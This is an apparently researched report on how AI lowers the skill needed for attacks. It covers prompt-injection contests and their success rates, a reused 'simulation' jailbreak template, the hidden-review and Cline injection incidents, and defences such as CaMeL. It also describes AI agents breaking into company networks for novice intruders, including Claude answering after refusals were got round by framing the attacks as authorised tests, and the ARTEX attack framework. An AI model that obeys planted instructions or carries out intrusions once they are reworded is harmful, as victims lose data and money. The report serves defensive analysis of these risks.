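David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some attacks will get through. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases. He fears the same pattern will repeat as companies add AI to most of their software.

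### Who succeeds in competitions

The largest test of who can mislead AI agents was a contest that the AI security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing a calendar or screening job applicants. Gray Swan later held a smaller contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

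| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Range between models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

Entrants in the first contest could either talk to the agent directly, as in a jailbreak, or plant text in something it would read. Planted text worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These are shares of sessions rather than single attempts, which is presumably why they average well above 3.4%. Planted text worked best for getting agents to take forbidden actions, with a success rate of 36.8%.

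According to Gray Swan's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the contest was open to beginners and offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed. It banned automated tools, so entrants had to write every attack by hand. Neither contest's organisers reported how many entrants succeeded at least once, or what training they had.

Gray Swan (2025) reported that five people tied for first place, each having broken 924 different combinations of model and task. That equals 44 tasks on each of 21 models, so they had probably broken every combination that counted. The top ten, about one entrant in 200, produced at least 14% of all the successes.

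Success was even more concentrated in the second contest, where the top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a small number of skilled participants, but persistence may also explain much of it. If the same 50 people made the most attempts and had the most successes, they averaged about 4,800 attempts each, 60 times the average for everyone else, and both groups succeeded about 3.2% of the time. The leaders may have chosen harder targets, though, in which case they were more skilled than the similar success rates suggest.

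A smaller contest shows more clearly where skill starts to matter. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event in September 2025 with 11 challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, and half of those first succeeded within about 20 minutes of starting a challenge. About 98% solved the easiest challenge, but only 34% solved the hardest, which required several steps to extract private staff reviews.

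Nearly everyone who solved the hardest challenge had also solved almost all the others. Of the 46 people who attempted it and solved fewer than ten challenges overall, only one succeeded. The organisers, HackerOne and Hack The Box, are companies with large followings among hackers, so even the weaker players probably knew more than the general public. The 98% also leaves out the 287 people who registered and solved nothing, some of whom may never have tried.

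### Copying a successful attack

As with jailbreaks, a beginner can borrow someone else's wording. In the second Gray Swan contest, one template worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. It presented the agent's situation as a simulation and the attacker's instructions as the controls. One entrant wrote all the successful versions.

The attacks most worth copying were those that had beaten the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and found that they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Someone who copies an expert's best attack may therefore succeed against almost any agent, whereas copying a routine one works only against poorly defended agents.

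The contest was easier in some ways than a real attack. Entrants could see the whole conversation that led up to the agent reading their text, knew which action they had to cause, and could watch what the agent did. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters. The restaurant owner in the example has none of these advantages, although he could subscribe to the same agent as Maya and practise on it.

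The contest was also harder because an attack usually counted only if the agent hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but met the concealment requirement in only about half of those. Entrants did not have to profit from a successful attack, though. An attacker who gets an agent to hide an email about a contract gains nothing unless he has a stake in the contract.

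### What happens when attackers keep trying

Because a real attacker can send a second email if the first one fails, developers measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of tests, from the best attacks in the 2025 contest and ran it on 19 models of the time. Attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of tasks with one attempt, depending on the model, and in close to 100% with ten attempts for most models.

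Anthropic has since reported much lower figures for some of its models in its system cards, which it publishes with new models. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the February 2026 card. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on the benchmark built from the 2025 contest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares two later models on another Gray Swan test.

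| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2025 contest benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2025 contest benchmark | 100 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
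| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when writing code, but attacks succeeded in most tests when it operated a screen, so much depends on the agent's job. Repeated attempts helped attackers in the screen tests, but in about a fifth of them even 200 attempts were not enough. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have worked within 25 tries, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others.

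Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 tests of an agent that browses the web. That is a very good result, but if the tests were a random sample of the situations such an agent meets, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Low attack success rates on a benchmark of old attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is. Gray Swan gave the companies that sponsored the 2025 contest its full collection of attacks to help them test new models. A low rate shows that recycled attacks rarely work, which hinders beginners who depend on them, but it is weaker evidence that the model can resist a new attack written by an expert. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to their target got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from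 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that tests have to keep changing for the same reason.

So skill may matter more against the best agents of 2026 than it did in 2025. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 contest meant to attract people of all backgrounds (Gray Swan, *Latest News*). The contest could provide better evidence about novices if the organisers record who enters.

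### Hidden reviews and a stolen password

Some real attacks have needed almost no skill to attempt. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers online that contained instructions telling AI models to review them favourably, hidden in white or tiny type. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most of the papers were in computer science, so the authors probably knew how language models work, but anyone who can change the colour of text could have done the same. Nobody knows whether the instructions got any of the papers a better review.

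Cline is a popular AI coding agent whose developers had set up another AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could post on the project's public page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that text in a report's title could make this second agent run commands. An attacker could then obtain the credentials that the developers used to publish Cline. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project and published his findings in February 2026.

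According to Khan, someone else found his test and used the method on the real project. On 17 February an intruder published an altered version of Cline that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded it in the roughly eight hours before the developers replaced it.

The attack on Cline started with a line of text, but reaching the credentials took detailed knowledge of how software projects build and publish code. Khan had that knowledge. Whoever followed him may have had it too, or may have needed only enough to adapt a working example. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so it isn't clear what the intruder gained.

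### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Maya could have avoided paying for the tarts even if nobody had recognised the restaurant's sentence as an attack. A developer can limit what an agent is allowed to do after it reads text from a stranger. Such restrictions work equally well regardless of the attacker's skill or resources, but they all make the agent less useful.

One approach is to take away permissions. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. Maya wouldn't let a restaurant owner use her card, so her agent should lose access to the card once it has opened his website, though it can still compare menus. But many of the jobs people want agents for consist of reading something and then acting on it, such as reading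 a shop's website and then paying for an item, which an agent couldn't do under this rule.

Another defence is to have the agent ask first. Before any payment, the program could show Maya the items, the price and the recipient, and wait for her approval. The program should take these details from the order itself, not from the model's description, because a misled model may describe a harmful action as routine. The agent must also be unable to bypass this step. Some entrants in the second Gray Swan contest tried to get coding agents to start another agent with its permission checks turned off.

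Asking users to approve an agent's actions takes their time and attention. Approving one payment is easy, but a coding agent may take hundreds of small actions in an afternoon, and a programmer who has to approve each of them will soon stop reading the requests. Developers can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting files or sending data to someone new, but an attacker can still misuse all the others.

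A more ambitious approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing which steps the agent takes. David C points to an early system of this kind, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For Maya, the program might look up restaurants, find one with a free table for six, and book it. The second model reads the websites and fills in details such as opening times, but it can't use any tools.

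Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each detail came from. Before each action, it checks rules, such as one that forbids sending Maya's private files to an address found on a website. The sentence about tarts reaches only the second model, which can't order anything, and the program has no step for buying food. This is close to what a parameterised query does for a database, although the separation is in the software around the models, not inside them.

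CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without its protection. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Someone has to write its rules, and if they are too strict, the user faces constant requests for approval.

CaMeL also can't stop websites from giving false information. The restaurant could still claim to have a free table when it doesn't, or get the second model to extract the wrong price. The design also doesn't suit tasks in which the text is supposed to determine the agent's next steps. If Maya tells her agent to read her manager's email and do whatever he or she asks, a program written before the agent reads the email can't include the right steps. The agent needs another way to check that the manager wrote the email, and limits on what even a genuine email can make it do.

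Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attacks. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to get their wording right, and failed requests to use a tool may expose them before they succeed. As with jailbreaks, monitoring is less likely to catch people who copy a working attack.

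## Novice intruders who let AI agents do the technical work

In 2026, people with limited hacking ability broke into ordinary company networks by telling an AI agent roughly what they wanted and letting it work out how to do it. The attacker in Monterrey worked this way but may have been an experienced hacker. Two other intruders, whose files investigators recovered the same year, seem to have known much less.

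### Six hundred firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Many firewalls also let staff connect from home, so anyone who takes one over has a way into the network behind it. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, a popular make, in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, concludes that the attacker was one person or a small group, probably motivated by money.

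The attacker used programs that searched the internet for FortiGate login pages left open to the public, then tried common passwords. This didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The captured devices didn't ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Each one held a file with more passwords and a description of the network, which helped the attacker get further in. At several organisations the attacker copied the complete database of staff passwords and targeted the backup servers. Criminals often target backups before a ransomware attack, in which they scramble a victim's files and charge for restoring them, because a company with working backups can refuse to pay.

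Attackers automated password guessing long before chatbots existed, and a novice could have done that part with existing tools. AI probably helped more inside the networks, because every victim's layout was different. The attacker used models from at least two companies, one to plan attacks and write programs, and another for extra help when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker gave a model a victim's entire internal layout, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining machines.

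Amazon's analysts would normally have attributed so many different programs to a well-funded team. But the programs weren't very good. Much of the code was for neat formatting, and it failed in unusual conditions. AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, enough to run standard hacking tools but not to improvise or fix a failed attack.

That limit shows in the attacker's own notes, which record repeated failures. Some targets had installed the relevant patch, others had closed the opening, and others ran a version that didn't have the flaw. The notes on one victim describe its most important machines as well protected. When the obvious methods failed, the attacker gave up and tried somebody else, which is easy when there are thousands of other firewalls to try. Ordinary precautions therefore still worked for the organisations that had taken them.

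There were probably fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the firewalls. Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried to break into, and reports no ransom demand or payment. It could see so much only because the attacker had left plans, programs and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could read.

### Fourteen companies

The other intruder seems to have relied on AI even more. In June 2026 security researchers at OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an analysis of files from a server he had broken into and was using to attack others. The server's owner noticed him, copied his working folder and passed it on. The folder held records of more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, including his instructions and the agents'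 written reasoning.

Even the intruder's Claude agent was stolen from a software developer, who had used it to design websites. In the logs, the developer's projects are followed directly by the intruder's attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the folder also contained other people's hijacked Claude agents, so this was probably his usual way of getting one.

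His instructions were often vague, sometimes just a couple of words telling Claude to look over a target. Claude then researched the services the target had exposed to the internet, identified likely weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in, and collected the data. The files document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

Claude blocked his requests nine times and Codex once, or about once in every hundred sessions. He presented his attacks as security tests that the targets had authorised, and when a model objected, he toned down his wording. Companies hire people to break into their networks and report the weak points, and those testers make many of the same requests. A model with access only to the conversation can't easily check whether the target hired the person making them.

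Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which an honest tester has no reason to do. He got his answers anyway, including a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the companies by how much their data might bring in. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that he also wanted to steal data from the online accounts of a private individual and family, but that request failed however he phrased it, and Claude replied that authorised tests don't target particular people.

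Claude also refused several times when OALABS asked it to help build a program for sorting through the logs, so its safeguards hindered the investigators after failing to stop the criminal. One of the researchers opposes stricter refusals, arguing that attackers would move to more permissive models and defenders would lose a useful tool. He has an obvious interest in the matter because he does this kind of work for a living, but the intruder was already using models at least a generation old, and similar ones were available elsewhere.

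The logs contain no evidence that the intruder made any money. He may have sold data through channels that the logs don't cover, or, like the thieves with thousands of bank passwords, he may have found nobody to sell to. Claude gave him a list of options that included extortion and selling access to the networks, but he would still have needed a buyer or a safe way to collect a ransom.

Criminals who already have a business are better placed to profit from AI-assisted break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Claude saved these people time on the break-ins, and they had other ways of making money from the results.

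The intruder, who OALABS believes is based in Ethiopia, was also bad at hiding his identity. He once asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name, education and location. A good hacker can be careless about his identity, but this intruder's vague instructions also suggest that he was a beginner.

Both cases came to light because the attackers were careless. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, have collected many more AI chat logs that attackers left exposed by mistake. These attackers range from beginners to skilled hackers and mostly use closed models, which run on the developer's computers, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Attackers who clean up after themselves leave fewer logs to find, so the exposed logs may well make AI-assisted hackers look clumsier than they are.

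### 832 banned accounts

An AI company can also see some of the attackers who don't leave their files where others can find them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the researchers chose these because they had enough detail about each to match its activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

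Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much Claude had contributed, and how much harm the user had done or might do. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Users mostly wanted help with preparation. Two thirds of them had Claude work on malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The score reflects how worrying the activity looked, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues report that more people of low and medium skill were asking for help inside live networks by the second half of the year, which would fit the firewall case. They also acknowledge that Anthropic had become better at detecting attackers, which may account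 for some of the rise.

Technical skill was one part of the score. When the researchers compared it with the rest of the score, the correlation was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest. Anthropic concludes that the people who get the most help from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

We can't conclude that beginners now do as much damage as experts, partly because Anthropic had to judge each person's skill largely from their activity on its service. An expert who lets Claude do the work may type the same short instructions as a beginner, and errors in measuring skill tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

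How accounts got into the sample could weaken it further. In an invented example, a company faces 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers. It catches all the high-risk ones, half of the low-risk skilled ones and a quarter of the low-risk unskilled ones, whose fumbling attracts little attention.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk attackers | 60 | 20 |
| Low-risk attackers | 40 | 80 |
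| High-risk attackers caught | 60 | 20 |
| Low-risk attackers caught | 20 | 20 |

Among all 200 attackers, 60% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled are high-risk. Among those caught, the shares are 75% and 50%. The correlation between skill and risk is 0.41 for all attackers but 0.25 for those caught, and the difference comes only from who gets caught. Other catch rates could make the correlation look stronger than it is, and nobody knows the real rates.

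The study also doesn't cover attackers whom Anthropic missed, those who used another company's model or ran one themselves, or those who gave up before doing anything worth banning. Most importantly, it doesn't show what the 832 users would have managed without Claude. To find that out, researchers need to test similar people on the same tasks without AI.

### A trial with chatbots

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND compared people attempting cyberattacks with and without AI chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill tried to break into practice systems, and the researchers gave chatbots to a randomly chosen half of them. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude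 Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The practice systems were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the organisers build a system with known weaknesses and hide a piece of text in it that proves a player has got in. RAND linked its tasks into three attack chains, each leading step by step to a complete break-in. Participants had eight hours.

AI had little measurable effect on how many people finished a chain, and the estimated effects were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without a chatbot. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience.

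An effect of 18 points would matter a lot if it were real, but this trial was too small to establish it. If half of the participants were novices, there would have been about 39 with AI and 39 without. Assuming around 30% of them finished, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way, so the true benefit could be zero or twice the estimate. The harder chains were even less informative. Almost nobody in either group finished them, so a chatbot could have helped with some of the steps without changing how many people finished.

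Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding". The chatbot may have taught them some basics, or just encouraged them to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither result was statistically significant.

Safeguards hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. One in five AI users therefore spent part of the eight hours trying to get past refusals.

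### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, without the participants, using the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it plain instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a program hung.

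One change was that novices no longer had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. When a novice asks a chatbot how to examine a server, it suggests a command, which she has to enter correctly in the right window before pasting back the output. She may not realise that an error message matters, or may leave out the line that explains it. She also has to decide when to drop an approach that isn't working. An agent enters the command itself, reads all of the output and tries something else within seconds. It can keep doing this for hundreds of attempts.

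The models were also better. Because RAND changed the model and the way of using it at the same time, we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. One hint comes from the logs of the Ethiopian intruder, who mostly used Claude Opus 4.5. That model came between the ones in RAND's two studies, and as an agent it was already good enough to get him into real companies.

The operators also changed in the retest, where RAND's researchers typed the instructions. They kept expertise out of their wording, but they knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a program that had stopped responding. Someone unfamiliar with computers might have had trouble installing Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues expect that obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain how to install the program.

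In at least one run, an AI model found traces of an earlier model's break-in and used them to save time. RAND treats this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an attack. It also means that not every result came from a fresh start, so the true cost may be higher, but the difference between $20 and $40 is too small to matter much.

A much more important limitation of the challenges is that the practice systems had no alarms and nobody defending them. On a company network, hundreds of failed attempts in an hour may set off an alarm, and a security team can then lock an account, disconnect a machine or close the opening. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests should include active defenders, although such tests cost far more and their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

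A challenge also has a way in, because somebody designed it to be solvable, but the firewall attacker kept meeting systems that no longer had the known weaknesses. The player also knows what to look for, whereas an intruder in a company network has to work out which of several thousand files is worth stealing. Claude did some of this for the man with the 14 companies when it ranked his victims by value.

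So the retest is good evidence about unmonitored systems with known weaknesses, of which there are plenty, but not about well-maintained ones. RAND concludes that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon.

### Whether beginners gain the most

If AI supplies missing skill, the least skilled people should benefit most. Che and colleagues found this in their study of novices with AI-written code. Among participants who tried tasks both with and without the code, the weaker ones closed an average of 47% of the gap between themselves and the best performers. The larger gain for novices in RAND's trial is also consistent with this, though that result is uncertain.

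NeuroGrid, a contest run by the security training company Hack The Box, suggests the opposite. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents throughout.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed challenges about four times as fast as those without. Weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because an agent was stuck in a loop and nobody on the team noticed. This suggests that agents are most useful to people who could do much of the work themselves and can tell when the agent is going wrong.

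The contest results look different when measured by how many challenges the teams solved instead of how fast they solved them. Across all the active teams, the share of challenges solved was 3.2 times as high with AI as without. Among the top 5% of teams it was only 1.7 times as high, because strong teams could solve many of the challenges anyway. AI also helped some of the weaker teams solve challenges they otherwise could not have, which is a gain even if it took them longer.

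NeuroGrid teams also chose whether to use AI rather than being assigned to, so those that used it may have been keener or better to begin with. The results also group teams by contest performance, which could understate how much AI helped beginners. A beginner team whose agent did very well would have finished high in the table and no longer counted as weak, while teams whose agents got stuck stayed at the bottom and made AI look slow there.

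The contest took place in 2025, and the need for supervision seems to have fallen since. In RAND's retest, the only supervision needed was restarting stalled programs. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams completed every challenge in its annual contest for businesses in 2024, three did in 2025, and 15 did in 2026. The challenges changed each year, so these figures measure ability only roughly, and they concern the best teams, but they suggest that experts have gained a lot from AI too. A beginner in 2026 may be able to do what took an expert in 2024 and still be far behind the experts of 2026.

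### Free attack tools in November 2026

A model can run most of an attack by itself if someone gives it hacking tools, a record of what it has found so far and a way to pass results from one stage to the next. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had built such a system around Claude Code and used it to spy on governments and infrastructure operators. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 of the catalogued techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. They attributed the higher score to the software that let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself.

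According to Anthropic, by September 2026 free programs reproduced much of what the spies had made. One heading in its report is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

The cases behind that heading are less clear. In one, a lone French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and media, using AI access stolen from others. Claude helped him develop an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, software that runs many websites. He also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. That is a lot for one person, but Anthropic doesn't say what he could have done unaided. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic also notes that it picked its most striking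 cases, not typical ones.

ARTEX, a free program that appeared in July 2026, made this kind of system available to many more people. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents plans and carries out the attack. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Some of these panels may belong to legitimate testers.

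The FBI warns that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to attack many organisations at once. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign, they took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX works with models from several companies, but attackers have mostly chosen DeepSeek's cheaper Chinese models. These showed no noticeable safeguards when users described their attacks as security tests.

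*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) collects other companies' findings. The security firm CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Palo Alto Networks traced 25 operations against at least 19 organisations to Chinese-speaking hackers who used a similar program called Cairn. These reports show that the programs work and that attackers are using them widely. They offer less evidence about novices, because investigators can identify the program used in an attack more easily than they can judge its user's skill. Experienced gangs also have good reason to use a program that can attack 200 organisations unattended.

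Published cases of AI-assisted attacks have risen steeply. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects them, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. In the others it only assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice. The site cautions that it counts only what people noticed and wrote up. The true increase could be smaller, because security companies have been looking much harder for AI since it became news, or larger, because many victims never find out how an intruder got in.

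On 30 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which says that programs like ARTEX don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they look for. They let attackers try more organisations, and more ways into each, in less time. CISA had already responded to many incidents involving these programs at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Its advice is mostly familiar, such as taking systems off the internet where possible, installing patches promptly and using phishing-resistant logins.

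Familiar precautions can still fail when attacks become more frequent. Suppose a small firm leaves an unpatched server online for ten days. If someone able to exploit it finds the server once every 200 days on average, the firm has about a 5% chance of a break-in. If AI agents raise that rate to once every ten days, with the same weakness and the same technique, the chance is about 63%.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks may be easier to detect because they generate so much suspicious activity. That may not matter to a thief who gets the data out before anyone reacts. Hultquist also said that the firms companies hire to respond to break-ins were stretched to capacity and that some were turning cases away.

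For that reason the FBI now advises organisations to have software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines immediately, and to have staff review its actions afterwards. The advice appears in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026), which uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

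## Estimating risk when almost anyone can try

Most organisations can't fix every weakness at once, so they score the risks and start with the highest. Of three widely used scoring systems, one lowers the score when an attack requires skill, one raises it when the attackers are skilled, and one leaves skill out. None of them includes an estimate of how many people will try. That number matters much more when an attack takes only an email or a subscription to an AI agent.

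### How existing scores treat skill

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard for certifying products such as smartcards. Evaluators look for weaknesses and score each one by adding up points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed to exploit it. According to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, expertise adds nothing if a layman could do it and 8 points if it takes several experts. Time adds 1 point for less than a week and up to 19 for more than six months. A higher total means that only a more capable attacker could succeed, and the standard grades attackers on four levels, from "Basic" to "High".

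At the lower levels of certification, a product can pass with a known weakness if exploiting it takes more than a Basic attacker, and the evaluator just records the weakness. If an AI agent later lets a layman exploit it in a day, the attack loses its points for expertise and most of its points for time. The product might then fail if re-evaluated. The evaluation manual already warns that information and attack tools on the internet can make an attacker substantially more capable.

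The *Risk Rating Methodology* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers, gives a higher likelihood of a successful attack when the likely attackers are more skilled. An assessor rates eight factors from 0 to 9 and averages them to get that likelihood. One factor is the attackers' skill, rated from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for experts at breaking into systems.

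Some of OWASP's volunteers thought this scale was backwards. In May 2018 one of them reversed it, so that the least skill scored 9 (OWASP, *User contributions*). Others changed it back. In the argument that followed, the same volunteer imagined an attack so easy that a baby could steal every credit card number with one click (OWASP, 2018). The original scale gives that attack 1 for skill, which lowers its estimated risk.

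Another volunteer replied that this factor describes the likely attackers, while the difficulty of the attack has its own factor. If two programs have the same bug and foreign intelligence services care about only one of them, that one is at greater risk. This is a fair reading of the method, but it's easy to see why people kept misreading it. OWASP has kept the original scale and no longer accepts changes to it.

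Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide what to patch first. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the factors it covers, such as whether an attacker can work over a network, needs an account or needs a user to do something, but the attacker's skill isn't among them. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, assumes the highest level of threat unless somebody enters better information. News that novices have begun to exploit a flaw therefore can't raise its base score. The security company Rapid7 (2023) points out that this score measures a flaw's severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk.

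### Scoring a dishonest email

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved a refund, the agent sometimes pays. The shop's website also has a flaw that leads to the same refunds, but exploiting it takes an experienced hacker. An assessor using OWASP's method might score the two weaknesses like this.

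| Factor | Technical flaw, skilled attackers | Email, unskilled attackers | Email, worst-case attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Motive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Size of group | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Intrusion detection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **5.75 (medium)** | **5.5 (medium)** | **6.5 (high)** |

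An assessor who pictures the attackers as ordinary customers gives the email attack a lower likelihood than the technical one, although it is easier to find and carry out. OWASP tells assessors to assume the worst-case attacker, which avoids this mistake. Anyone on the internet can email the shop, including professional criminals, so the assessor scores skill as 9 and the likelihood becomes high.

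Even then, a flaw that any customer could exploit scores only 0.75 higher than the technical flaw. The size of the group gets the maximum score of 9 in both cases because the shop is open to anonymous internet users. The method therefore gives the same score whether ten or ten thousand of them try.

### Counting the successes

A rough estimate of how often an attack will work needs four numbers:

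expected successes = people × share who try × attempts each × success rate per attempt

Take a chatbot with 10 million users. If 0.1% of them try to get past its safeguards, that is 10,000 people. If each makes five attempts, and one attempt in 5,000 works (a rate of 0.0002), the company should expect

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.0002 = 10 successes.

The company knows how many users it has and can get some idea of the next two numbers from its records. The success rate is harder to estimate, because a tester who made 1,000 attempts on this chatbot would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the safeguards held. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each of the last three numbers is really three times as high as the company thinks, it should expect 270 successes instead of 10.

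An average success rate also hides differences between attackers. Suppose 10,000 people each have a success rate of 0.0002. The average would be the same if 1% of them had a rate of 0.02 and the rest had no chance. The expected number of successes would also be the same, but the number of people who succeed at least once can be very different.

| Attempts each | Expected successes in either world | People who succeed if all share the rate | People who succeed if only 1% can |
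|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
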